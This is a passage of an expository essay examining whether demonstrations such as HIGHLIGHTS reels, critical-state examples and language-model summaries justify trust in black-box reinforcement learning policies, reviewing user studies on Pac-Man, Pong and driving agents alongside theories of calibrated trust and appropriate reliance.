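# Do demonstrations of behaviour justify trust in black-box reinforcement learning policies?

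## Trust, reliance and traceability when the policy is a black box

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After the agent acts and its surroundings change, it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, it learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play video games, steer simulated cars and move robot arms. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. When a neural network encodes the policy, people can watch what the agent does but cannot tell from the network why it does it, so the policy is a black box to them.

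One proposed remedy is to show people demonstrations, which are recordings of the agent at work, so that they understand the policy as a whole and can decide whether to trust it. Demonstrations might well raise trust, but readers can easily mistake an experiment that measures this increase for evidence that the policy deserves it.

### A small gridworld

*Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) uses a small toy problem. The board has 11 by 11 squares, and a wall around the edge leaves 81 squares inside. The agent starts on one of these and has to reach a target. Each square it can stand on is a state, and each move to a neighbouring square is an action. Reaching the target adds 50 to the agent's reward, and every step subtracts 1. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the target or after 100 steps.

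An episode's return is the sum of its rewards. An agent that needs 14 steps gets a return of 50 − 14 = 36, and one that wanders until time runs out gets −100. Most algorithms also give later rewards slightly less weight, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The figures here are undiscounted.

A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state and then following its policy. Three steps from the target, a step in the right direction has a Q-value of 50 − 3 = 47. A step in the wrong direction adds two moves, which lowers the value to 45, so the choice hardly matters. If there is a hole beside the agent that ends the episode with −50, as in a harder version of the same board, one available move has a value of about −50 while another still has a value of 47. A state like this, where the choice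 of action matters greatly by the agent's own estimates, is called a critical state.

How does an agent come by such numbers? One classic method is Q-learning, which Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

After taking action a in state s, the agent receives reward r and lands in state s′. It adds r to the best estimate available from s′, then moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way toward that sum. If the old estimate is 40, r is −1, the best estimate from s′ is 48 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 40 + 0.1 × (47 − 40) = 40.7.

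The gridworld's Q-values fit in a table of 81 rows, which a person could check by hand, but larger problems have too many states for this. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, trained policies for a simulated motorway where the state includes the car's lane, position and heading, and the relative positions, headings and speeds of nearby cars. Five nearby cars, at four numbers each, add twenty numbers to the state. Even if each number is rounded to ten levels, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and checking a million a second would take about three million years.

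A neural network replaces the table with a formula. It takes the state as a list of numbers, transforms it through layers of arithmetic, and outputs an action or a probability for each action. Each weight affects the output in a great many states, so no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "brake for pedestrians". Anyone with access to the network can feed it a state and note the action, but as Huang and colleagues point out, nobody can do this for every state. The network also outputs an action in states that never came up in training, and that action may be a poor one. Altmann and colleagues trained their gridworld agent from a single starting square, so starting it from any of the other 80 creates a distribution shift, a difference between the situations it learned in and those it meets later.

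### The claim, and the word "traceability"

Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and finds four ways of explaining a whole policy. Researchers can build the policy in a readable form, make the description of the problem readable, offer visual tools for exploring the policy, or summarise its behaviour. Demonstrations are a type of summary in which an algorithm picks a small set of recordings to represent the rest of the agent's behaviour.

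Altmann and colleagues argue for one such algorithm, REACT, which searches for starting positions that lead to varied behaviour. They think showing only the agent's best behaviour is not enough. REACT is meant to "enhance the traceability of learned behaviors", thereby "fostering greater trust in the black-box ...". Varied examples are supposed to make behaviour easier to trace, and traceable behaviour is supposed to make people trust the policy. They also assume, without saying so, that more trust would be good, but whether it would be depends on the policy.

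"Traceability" has no agreed definition in this context. A workable one is how well a person can follow the agent from situation to action to outcome, which can be tested by asking the person what the agent will do next. Regulators use the word to mean keeping records from which an auditor can later reconstruct what a system did. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Such records don't ensure that a person can predict the agent, since someone who reads a perfect log of ten million steps may still be unable to predict the next one. Nor are they always necessary, since a person who has watched a gridworld agent for five minutes may predict it very well without a log.

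### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Much of the vocabulary of trust and reliance comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude of expecting an agent to help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the resulting behaviour, such as switching the autopilot on or leaving it on. Trust makes reliance more likely, but workload and self-confidence also affect it. An operator may trust a controller and still leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People also rely on systems they distrust when they have no choice.

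Lee and See begin with cases of too much and too little trust in automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and gave up the benefits, so more trust would have helped them, but it would not have helped the ship's crew.

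The aim must therefore be appropriate trust, and Lee and See distinguish several ways in which trust can be inappropriate. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and what the automation can do, and overtrust is trust that exceeds that capability. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. A viewer who rates their trust at 6 out of 7 for a policy that nearly always succeeds, and at 5.5 for one that fails two times in five, has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust depends on the particular function and moment, as when a passenger trusts a car on an empty motorway but not near a pedestrian crossing. Calibrated trust in the full sense needs all three, so that it varies with how well the agent performs, across agents and across situations. A demonstration that makes everybody slightly more trusting of every agent in every situation improves neither resolution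 nor specificity.

Lee and See also sort the information on which people base their trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A demonstration supplies information about performance. Viewers can infer the process from it, but when the process is a neural network, they have little to check that inference against.

Trust can also be right by accident. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example is a user who trusts a model because its interface looks polished. The model may be excellent, since well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models. The trust is still unwarranted, because the user would have trusted a useless model with the same interface just as much.

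Reliance is a behaviour, and it is justified when the person's evidence supports it. Someone who hands over control after watching five clips chosen by the manufacturer may get a good result without having had good grounds, while a person with excellent grounds for relying on a policy that succeeds 95% of the time may still encounter one of its failures.

Trust that comes from watching behaviour, which Jacovi and Miller call extrinsic, is trust in how someone selected the cases. It is sound only if those cases represent the ones the agent will meet. This is a problem for demonstrations when an algorithm selects unusual episodes, because they are unrepresentative by design. A viewer may learn from them where the agent fails but can't use them to estimate how often it does.

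Later work has tried to define appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system. Under the older definition, reliance is appropriate if people end up following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, but this credits people with good judgement even when they would have given the same answer without the advice. Schemmer and colleagues introduced a newer definition in 2023 that covers only cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice. It is based on how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a correct answer despite wrong advice.

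Raees and Papangelis's review gives some reason for caution about examples in particular. In the three studies it lists under example-based explanation, the examples had no effect on appropriate reliance. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments in the review concern advice that a person can accept or refuse one decision at a time. A policy takes many actions in a row, and a person who has handed over control often cannot compare each action with what they would have done.

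### What the measures capture

Rating scales are the easiest way to measure trust. Participants mark, usually from one to five or one to seven, how far they agree with a statement such as "I trust this robot". This measures only their attitude. Raees and Papangelis note that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Jacovi and Miller add that there is no trust to measure without risk, a condition many experiments fail to meet, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task is close to pointless. A single rating of a single policy also cannot show whether trust is calibrated, however many people supply one.

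In a takeover question, the experimenter shows participants a situation and asks whether they would take control from the agent. Huang and colleagues used such questions alongside rating scales for a better and a worse driving policy. The questions are useful because the answers show in which situations people would let the agent continue. But the answers partly depend on how good participants believe they are at the task. Survey answers also have no real consequences, so participants don't risk a crash by leaving the agent in control, and cautious ones can take over in every situation without penalty.

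In a paid delegation task, participants choose whether to do the task themselves or let the agent do it, and their pay depends on the result. This measure comes closest to reliance as Lee and See define it, because participants now stand to lose money. A participant who cares only about expected pay should delegate when they think the agent is more likely to succeed than they are. Their choice therefore indicates which they think is more likely to succeed, but not by how much. It indicates this less clearly if they dislike gambling or enjoy playing the game themselves.

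Asking participants to predict an agent's next move in a given situation tests traceability directly. Jacovi and Miller treat such predictions as a useful proxy for the ability to anticipate a system, but say that they do not measure trust. A viewer who has learned that a car never stops at empty crossings can predict it perfectly and still refuse to get in. Learning this makes the car more traceable to the viewer and ought to lower their trust in it. The score also depends on which situations the experimenter picks. Somebody who predicts every move on an open board may have no idea what the agent does beside a hole.

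Finally, participants can watch two agents and pick the better one. Guessing is right 50% of the time, so accuracy reliably above 50% shows that viewers can tell better agents from worse ones. The other measures show this only if the experimenter compares agents. A correct choice does not show that the better agent is good enough to use. For example, someone who succeeds 80% of the time alone should use neither of two policies that succeed 60% and 50% of the time.

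### How more trust can give worse results

Suppose a person working alone succeeds at a task 80% of the time. Half of the available policies are good and succeed 95% of the time, and the other half are bad and succeed 60% of the time. The two kinds look the same from the outside. The person can either rely on a policy, which means letting it do the task, or do the task themselves. The overall success rate then depends only on how often the person relies on each kind of policy.

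| Reliance on the good policy | Reliance on the bad policy | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 78.75% |
| 80% | 80% | 78% |
| 80% | 20% | 84% |
| 100% | 100% | 77.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 87.5% |

Suppose that without a demonstration, the person relies on the policy half the time, whether it is good or bad. They succeed 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 80 = 87.5% of the time with the good policy and 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 80 = 70% with the bad one, for an average of 78.75%. If a persuasive demonstration raises reliance on both policies to 80%, success rises to 92% with the good policy but drops to 64% with the bad one, so the average falls to 78% even though trust has increased. If a demonstration instead leads people to rely on the good policy 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, they succeed 92% and 76% of the time, for an average of 84%.

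Relying more on every policy improves results whenever the average policy outperforms the person. Here it does not, because the average policy succeeds 77.5% of the time and the person 80%. It would if more than four in seven of the available policies were good, or if the person succeeded less than 77.5% of the time. Being able to tell good policies from bad ones helps in all of these cases.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) give terms for this difference in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They wrote about single recommendations, but the idea carries over to whole policies. Their baseline is the better of two fixed rules, always using the AI or never using it, which here gives 80%. Their benchmark is what a perfectly rational person could achieve with the information available. If the demonstrations reveal which policy is which, that person always relies on the good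 policy and never on the bad one, which gives 87.5% with 50% reliance overall. They divide any shortfall from the benchmark into loss from relying too much or too little, and loss from relying in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

The person who relies on each policy half the time has the ideal overall level of reliance, so their whole 8.75-point shortfall is discrimination loss, which comes from relying in the wrong cases. Someone who relies on both policies 80% of the time falls 9.5 points short, 6 from relying too much and 3.5 from discrimination loss. Someone who relies on one policy 80% of the time and the other 20% also has an overall level of 50%, and loses only 3.5 points, all to discrimination. An experimenter who recorded only average reliance could not distinguish this person, at 84%, from the first, at 78.75%.

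In an experiment with only the good policy, the demonstration that raises reliance from 50% to 80% also raises success from 87.5% to 92%, so it appears to help. The same demonstration does harm when bad policies are as common as good ones, but the experiment's data would not show this. Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust guards against this error. Researchers measure trust, make the system actually worse or better, and measure trust again. Only the part of the trust that changes with the system is warranted.

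The result of an experiment with demonstrations can therefore count as evidence for the claim only if we know who watched, what they saw, and what the comparison group got. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, who may not notice what an engineer would. The comparison matters because selected clips may do better than a bare success rate but no better than a minute of ordinary footage. The experiment also has to include a bad policy, so that people have the chance to trust it less.

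## Highlight videos of game-playing agents

Watching an agent is the simplest way to learn how it behaves, but Amir and Amir (2018) argue in *HIGHLIGHTS* that this works badly. Much of what an agent does is uneventful, such as a self-driving car sitting in traffic for an hour. People who have to watch all of it stop paying attention and may miss the few informative moments. Sports scouts deal with the same problem by cutting a player's games down to a highlight reel. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm makes such a reel for an agent, and it has since become a standard benchmark for newer ways of summarising policies.

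### How the algorithm picks its clips

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent through a number of simulated episodes and gives each state along the way an importance score,

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where the maximum and minimum range over the actions available in s. The score is the gap between the best and the worst thing the agent could do there, by its own estimates. A driver who can take either of two turns and arrive at the same time is in a state with a low score. A driver approaching a motorway exit is in a state with a high one, because missing the exit means a long detour.

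In the gridworld described earlier, an open state three steps from the target scores 47 − 45 = 2, and a state beside a hole scores 47 − (−50) = 97. A highlight reel of this agent would therefore show almost only moments beside holes.

The algorithm keeps a list of the highest-scoring states so far. While the list has room, any state can join it. Once it is full, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring one if its own score is higher. A single state means little to a viewer, so the algorithm also saves the states around it. In Amir and Amir's experiments, each clip covered 40 states, with 29 before the important one and 10 after it. To prevent overlapping clips, the algorithm then ignores the next 50 states, even if something more dangerous happens in them. Amir and Amir ran 50 games for each agent and kept five clips.

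The five highest scores may all come from much the same situation, which makes most of the reel repetitive. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state only with the most similar state on the list, and replaces that state if the new one scores higher. Suppose the list holds a moment beside a hole, scored 97, and a moment at a junction, scored 10. In the basic version, a second moment beside the hole, scored 96, would replace the junction. In the variant, it is compared with the first moment beside the hole and scores lower, so the junction stays.

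The algorithm ignores how the episode turned out, so it can include a clip of the agent failing at a critical moment as easily as one of it succeeding. Its "highlights" therefore differ from those in scouting videos, which tend to show only successes. The algorithm needs the agent's Q-values, so someone with access to the agent has to run it, and a buyer who has only recordings cannot make or check such a video.

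### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir tested the reels on the game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets for 10 points each and avoids ghosts. Larger "power" pellets are worth 50 points and let the player eat ghosts for a while, for 200 points each. The researchers trained three agents, for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average, respectively, so the question of which was better had a correct answer. None of them was a black box in the strict sense, because each calculated its Q-values as a weighted sum of seven features of the board.

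Forty people took part in the first experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After learning the rules and passing a quiz, they watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the score hidden, and chose which agent should play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice. Everyone judged all three pairs of agents with three kinds of summary: a highlight reel, five random clips, and the first five clips of play. The random clips represent ordinary behaviour because they mostly show common situations, while the first five clips represent what a person would see if they watched from the start until they ran out of time.

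Participants chose the better agent more often with highlights than with either alternative. Amir and Amir report an odds ratio of 2.38 against random clips, meaning that the odds of a right choice were 2.38 times as high with highlights. If 60% of choices had been right with random clips, 78% would have been right with highlights. The advantage was statistically reliable only when participants compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes. Participants could tell the best agent from the worst even with random clips, but they found the two weaker agents hard to tell apart with any summary.

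The odds ratio against the opening clips was 12.09. These clips misled people most when they compared the agents trained for 200 and 2,000 episodes, which should have been the easiest choice. Participants often called the better agent's play risky, and Amir and Amir suspect that this agent took more chances early in the game.

A second experiment with 48 new participants replaced the opening clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. This time the basic highlight reels beat random clips for all three pairs of agents, with an odds ratio of 3.06, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better still, at 5.15. The two kinds of reel differed reliably only on the hardest pair, the agents with 200 and 400 episodes of training, where HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had an odds ratio of 4.2 over the basic version. Participants often explained their choice by noting that one clip showed the 200-episode agent being eaten. They happened to be right,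 but a better agent also gets eaten sometimes, and a reel that included one of its deaths could have led them to choose the worse agent.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, asked whether the result would hold for neural networks. They trained three agents for 5 million steps each on an Atari version of the game, using networks that took screen pixels as input. One got the game's normal points as its reward, one got a reward only for power pellets, and one got the normal points plus a heavy penalty for being eaten.

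Huber and colleagues first had to change the importance score. The Atari controller allows nine actions, several of which do the same thing, and two of the three agents largely avoided some of them. The Q-values of actions that an agent hardly ever tries can be arbitrarily low, so the lowest Q-value is uninformative. They therefore used the gap between the highest and the second-highest Q-value. The new score picks out states where only one action will do, whereas the original picks out states where at least one action would be a disaster. If an agent beside a hole has two safe moves worth 47 and 45, the original formula gives the state 97 and the new one gives it 2. Huang and colleagues use yet another formula for their driving policies.

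The 133 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, fell into four groups. Two groups saw highlight reels and two saw reels of randomly sampled clips. One group of each kind also saw saliency maps, a green overlay on the parts of the screen that contributed most to the network's choice. Every reel had five clips of 21 states. Huber and colleagues made ten different random reels per agent so that the results would not depend on one lucky or unlucky sample.

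In the comparison task, each participant chose a player from each of the three pairs of agents. Without saliency maps, the highlights group got 2.1 out of 3 right on average and the random group 1.63, a significant difference (p = 0.014). Guessing would give 1.5, which is inside the random group's confidence interval of 1.34 to 1.91, so these viewers may have learned nothing from ordinary clips about which agent was better. With saliency maps, the highlights group scored 71% and the random group 65%, which was not a significant difference. Participants who watched random clips seemed to do better with the maps than without them (65% compared with 54%), but this difference also fell just short of significance (p = 0.062).

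Huber and colleagues, following Lee and See, describe the task as a measure of appropriate trust, but it covers only part of what Lee and See meant, because participants could not reject both agents. People who choose correctly 70% of the time still put the worse agent in charge three times in ten.

### What viewers learned about an agent's aims

Huber and colleagues tested whether participants could tell what each agent was trying to do, which is different from knowing which agent plays better. Before comparing the agents, participants watched a reel of each one, described its strategy and chose up to three objects, such as ghosts or power pellets, that mattered most to it. They gained points for correct choices and lost points for wrong ones.

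Highlights helped more here than in the comparison task. Summed over the three agents, the average score was 2.5 with highlights and 1.5 with random clips (p = 0.008). With saliency maps added, the scores were 2.55 and 0.73 respectively. The maps did not improve participants' choice of objects. They may have improved the written descriptions, which scored 2.13 with highlights and maps and 1.50 with highlights alone, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.088).

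Most participants hardly used the green overlay. In the strategy task, fewer than a third of their justifications mentioned it. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good when the green was spread widely over the screen, because it seemed to be taking more into account, but the agent had not yet learned which information was important. These viewers took a sign of poor training as a reason for trust, which could happen even if the overlay represented the network perfectly.

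*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) instead adds reward decomposition, in which the agent learns a separate Q-value for each kind of reward and acts on the sum. On the gridworld, the right move's value of 47 would split into +50 for the target and −3 for the steps, and the wrong move's 45 into +50 and −5. A bar chart of the parts shows that both moves lead to the target and differ only in the penalty for steps. Developers have to build this in before training and can't add it to a finished policy.

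The study tested highlights and random sampling, each with and without these bars. After exclusions, 127 people judged agents in a motorway simulation and 159 judged agents in Pac-Man. The motorway agents got rewards of different sizes for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. The Pac-Man agents favoured normal pellets, power pellets or edible ghosts. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

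The bars improved the answers in both settings, most clearly in Pac-Man (p < 0.001). Without bars, highlights led to better answers than random clips in Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but made no significant difference on the motorway, where Septon and colleagues suspect there was less variety of behaviour to show. When people had the bars, their answers did not differ significantly between highlights and random clips in either setting.

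The design favoured the bars in two ways. The bars nearly gave participants the answer to the question they were asked, and Septon and colleagues accept that the method may have suited the task too well. People with bars also saw still images while the others saw videos, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the bars from the effect of having time to study a picture.

Combining highlights and bars worked best in one hard case, a motorway agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who had both were right 55% of the time, against 44% for random states with bars, 26% for highlight videos and 18% for random videos. Results were much weaker for the Pac-Man agent that prioritised ghosts. When asked whether it put ghosts or normal pellets first, 31% of people with highlights and bars answered correctly, as did 30% with highlight videos, 20% with random states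 and bars, and 12% with random videos. The two highlight groups did better than the others, but all four scored below the one third expected from guessing among the three possible answers, so there is no sign that any group had learned this agent's main priority.

### Satisfaction and confidence

The results don't support the idea that viewers can tell how much a summary has taught them, so developers can't rely on asking them which one to use.

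Amir and Amir's participants rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, highlights led to better choices than random clips did for the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes, but people were no more confident. In the second, highlights improved choices for all three pairs, and confidence again did not differ. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made people more confident than the basic version did on both the hardest and easiest pairs, though it reliably improved accuracy only on the hardest of the two. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers can't judge whether a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

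Participants also saw two summaries of the same agent and said which was more helpful. In the first experiment, they reliably preferred highlights only when the agent was the best of the three. Highlights of a skilled agent show skills such as luring ghosts in and then eating them, which participants mentioned when they explained their ratings. A weak agent has fewer skills to show, and its less accurate Q-values may lead the algorithm to choose clips badly. In either case, the ratings partly reflect the agent's skill rather than the quality of the summary.

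Huber and colleagues asked participants to rate their satisfaction after each task on a scale from 1 to 5. After the strategy task, people who saw highlights were significantly more satisfied than people who saw random clips, both without saliency maps (3.63 against 3.17) and with them (3.52 against 3.12). This was consistent with their performance on the task. After the comparison task, the group that saw highlights without maps was not significantly more satisfied, even though it had chosen better agents.

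In the strategy task, the same group had one of the best scores and was slightly more confident than the others. But its members also gave more reasons that were unsupported by what they had seen (0.66 per person, compared with 0.38 in the next-highest group). Huber and colleagues treat this as a curiosity to investigate further, since it did not recur in the comparison task.

The mismatch is larger in Septon and colleagues' results. In Pac-Man, the groups with bars gave far better answers than the group with highlight videos, yet all three groups rated their explanations between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7. Only the group with random videos was less satisfied, at 4.93. On the motorway, the bars again improved the answers, but satisfaction and confidence did not differ between the groups. A developer comparing these methods by satisfaction survey would have had no reason to choose the one that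 worked best.

### A language model's description instead of clips

Viewers of a highlight reel have to work out for themselves what the clips have in common. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a large language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to do this. It runs the agent for 50 episodes and uses fixed rules to turn each observation and action into a sentence, for instance that there is a key to the left and the agent turned left. It then gives this log to the model with instructions to describe the agent's policy. It generates ten summaries and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It ranks the summaries by how close their numbers are to the average and keeps the fifth, as a compromise between very general and very specific descriptions.

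In the user study, 192 people compared these texts with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door on a small grid. One agent could see everything in front of it and succeeded 93% of the time. A second saw only a 3-by-3 area and succeeded 77% of the time, and a third moved at random and never succeeded.

Each participant watched two minutes of full episodes from one of the two trained agents, then read the written summary and watched the highlight reel, in an order that varied between participants. Participants rated the written summary higher than the reel on every scale, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5% thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

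Each person then got either texts or reels, one for each of the three agents, and had to match each to one of three 20-second videos of agents at work. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for the agent with full sight (p = 0.31), the random agent (p = 0.41) or the short-sighted agent (p = 0.39). The paper's abstract claims that the texts "match or surpass" the videos on this task, but the tests don't support "surpass". They don't prove a match either, because a study of this size could miss a moderate difference in either direction. For the short-sighted agent, people with texts were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate.

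The comments help explain why people liked the texts. Several participants said that a video has to be interpreted while the text was objective, or that the text told them why the agent acted as it did. One wrote that the agent seemed to turn at random corners and that "the summary explains why". But the language model had no access to the agent's network or Q-values. It worked from a log of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reason in the text was inferred from behaviour, as a viewer's would have been. The participants seem to have mistaken the model's interpretation of the behaviour for an account of the agent's reasoning.

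That interpretation is sometimes wrong. Admoni and colleagues asked six experts, all graduate students in reinforcement learning, to watch videos of the agents and write their own summaries. The model's texts covered about 81% of the experts' points, and the experts confirmed about 82% of the texts' points, counting partial agreement as half in both cases. One text claimed that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", which no expert who had watched that agent could confirm. More recent language models may make fewer such mistakes. The user study did not test whether false sentences mislead readers, and a reader who has only the text cannot check it. The clips in a highlight reel may be a misleading selection, but each one shows something the agent did.

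### What a reel of high-stakes moments leaves out

An obvious objection to HIGHLIGHTS is that viewers who see only an agent's most critical moments learn little about what it does the rest of the time. Each reel in Huber and colleagues' study showed 105 of 10,000 recorded states, or about 1%. The random reels were just as short, but their clips were typical of the agent's behaviour.

Suppose two agents on the gridworld avoid the holes equally well, but one reaches the target in 14 steps, for a return of 36, while the other wanders for 60 steps, for a return of −10. Clips taken beside the holes could look much the same for both. Amitai and Amir (2022) make a similar point in *I Don't Think So* about comparing good agents, which may act alike in the states that matter most to both and differ everywhere else.

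Amir and Amir answer that ordinary behaviour tells people even less. A video of a car driving along an empty motorway does not show what it will do when another car cuts in or a pedestrian steps into the road. Their data support this comparison. Random clips were worse than highlights for ranking agents in both of their experiments, and the opening clips were worse again. Huber and colleagues found the same for neural networks, and random clips were also worse for working out an agent's goals. These results count against treating ordinary footage as the safe and neutral choice.

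In these experiments, participants only ranked agents, described their aims or matched summaries to videos. Nobody had to predict an agent's next move, estimate how often it fails or decide whether it was good enough to use. How often an agent fails and whether it is good enough to use both depend on how common each situation is, which a reel of moments chosen for their high stakes can't show.

Amir and Amir concede much of this. Their participants often justified a choice by a single event. They therefore recommend that summaries reflect how likely each situation is, and tell viewers so, to keep viewers from giving an event too much or too little weight. The reels in their experiments did not do this.

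Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, offer evidence for a broader mix. They trained agents with different strengths and weaknesses in a video game and chose clips for the reels by several criteria, including how often the agent visits a state and how certain it is about what to do there. Showing only good moments or only bad ones gave people false expectations of how the agent would perform. Clips of frequently and rarely visited states gave them a more accurate idea of its general ability. However, a mixed reel needs more clips or leaves less room for the critical ones, which is a drawback because summaries are meant for people who will not watch for long.

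The importance score also relies on the agent's own value estimates, a problem that adding ordinary clips does not solve. An agent that has never learned that a hole is dangerous will give similar values to stepping into it and walking past it. The state then scores close to zero and stays out of the reel, although a person deciding whether to trust the agent needs to see it. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may fail to recognise states that people would find important, and suggest pooling the scores of several agents, which might help if the others have learned that the hole is dangerous. But the algorithm can only choose among states that came up while it was running the agent, so a hole in a corner that the agent did not visit in those 50 games won't appear in the reel, whichever agents score the states.

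## Critical states of a driving policy

Unlike people comparing two Pac-Man players, who have to pick one, a passenger can refuse to get into a self-driving car, or take the wheel once it is moving. Huang and colleagues designed their demonstrations for these two decisions. Like Amir and Amir, they start from the observation that most moments in a task hardly matter, so they show people what the policy does in critical states, such as when the vehicle in front brakes hard.

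In one example, a car's own estimates identify three states as critical: a red light, a pedestrian on a crossing, and an empty crossing. The car stops in all three. One viewer sees that stopping at an empty crossing is a mistake and declines to ride. Another rides anyway, but has noticed that no example showed a pedestrian stepping into the road away from a crossing, and is ready to take over if that happens. Spotting an error on the screen is easier than noticing that a situation is missing.

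### How to score a state

Huang and colleagues give two definitions of a critical state. One uses the probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions. Entropy measures how evenly these are spread. It is zero if the policy always picks the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. A state s is critical if

H(π(·|s)) < t,

where π(·|s) is the set of action probabilities in s, H is their entropy and t is a threshold that the researchers choose.

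Ordinary training can produce a policy that almost always picks the same action in a given state, which would make every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds α times the policy's entropy to the reward at every step. The agent then learns to act randomly where its choice has little effect on the return and decisively where the effect is large. They say the approach can be applied to any policy trained this way, and that finding the critical states requires only the policy's action probabilities or Q-values, without access to the network's internals.

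The other definition uses Q-values. A state is critical if

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t,

where the mean is the average over all available actions. It is the return the agent expects if it picks its next action at random, so the score is the expected cost of one random action. Huang and colleagues found this version more reliable in practice, because a policy can learn to collect the entropy bonus without really acting at random. For instance, it can vary its output within a range that the simulator cuts off to a single action.

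HIGHLIGHTS subtracts the worst Q-value instead of the mean, and Huber and colleagues subtract the second-best. The choice of formula affects which states people see. Suppose a car with four possible actions has a lorry alongside it. Three actions are fine and the fourth steers into the lorry. In another state, an obstacle blocks the road and only one action gets past it.

| State | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus mean | Best minus second-best |
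|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry alongside | 10, 9, 9, −10 | 20 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Road blocked | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |

A one-state summary would show the lorry under the HIGHLIGHTS formula and the blocked road under the other two. Selecting by entropy would also show the blocked road, because the policy's choice is less random there. In theory, a maximum-entropy policy picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α). With α at 1, it would choose the three safe actions beside the lorry about 58%, 21% and 21% of the time, but it would almost always choose the best action at the blocked road.

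The difference between the two measures grows with the number of actions. Huang and colleagues divided their car's steering range into 200 actions to calculate the scores. If 195 of them are worth 10 and the five that hit the lorry are worth −10, the mean is 9.5. The state then scores only 0.5 by their formula, which subtracts the mean from the best value, but 20 by best minus worst. Neither measure is right in general, because subtracting the worst value gives full weight to an action the policy may never come close to taking, while subtracting the mean treats all mistakes as equally likely.

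### Planted errors in Pong

Before testing trained policies, Huang and colleagues checked how people react to particular errors. They used the video game Pong, where each player moves a paddle to hit a ball past the other. A state is critical when the ball has almost reached the player's own paddle. They assembled sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one error, and divided 72 people from Mechanical Turk into six groups. One group saw a correct set. Another saw a set that lacked a critical state, which suggested that the policy would miss balls coming from above. Two groups saw sets that included a state where the action mattered little, and a fifth saw the policy take a wrong action in a critical state. The last group saw no states and read only that the policy wins 95% of the time.

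Participants who saw the wrong action trusted the policy much less than those who saw the correct set, were much less willing to deploy it and thought it needed much more help (p < 0.0001 for each). Missing or unnecessary critical states did not significantly change any of these ratings. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. The groups were also small, about 12 people each if they were equal in size, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

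Participants also said whether they would take control in each of six situations. They had seen these situations at the start and had agreed that only two were critical. In one of these two, participants who saw the wrong action took over more often than those who saw the correct set (p = 0.05). They also did so in a third situation that was only weakly critical (p < 0.01). Missing and unnecessary states seemed to make people take over somewhat more often in the two critical situations, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.11).

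Almost half of the people who saw the correct set took control in a critical situation, even though they had watched the policy act correctly in a similar one. They tended to do so less often than people who had read only the success rate. Nothing was at stake, so they may have taken control out of caution rather than distrust. But if people are this cautious with real machines, a demonstration that makes them intervene less could be useful.

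### Two driving policies

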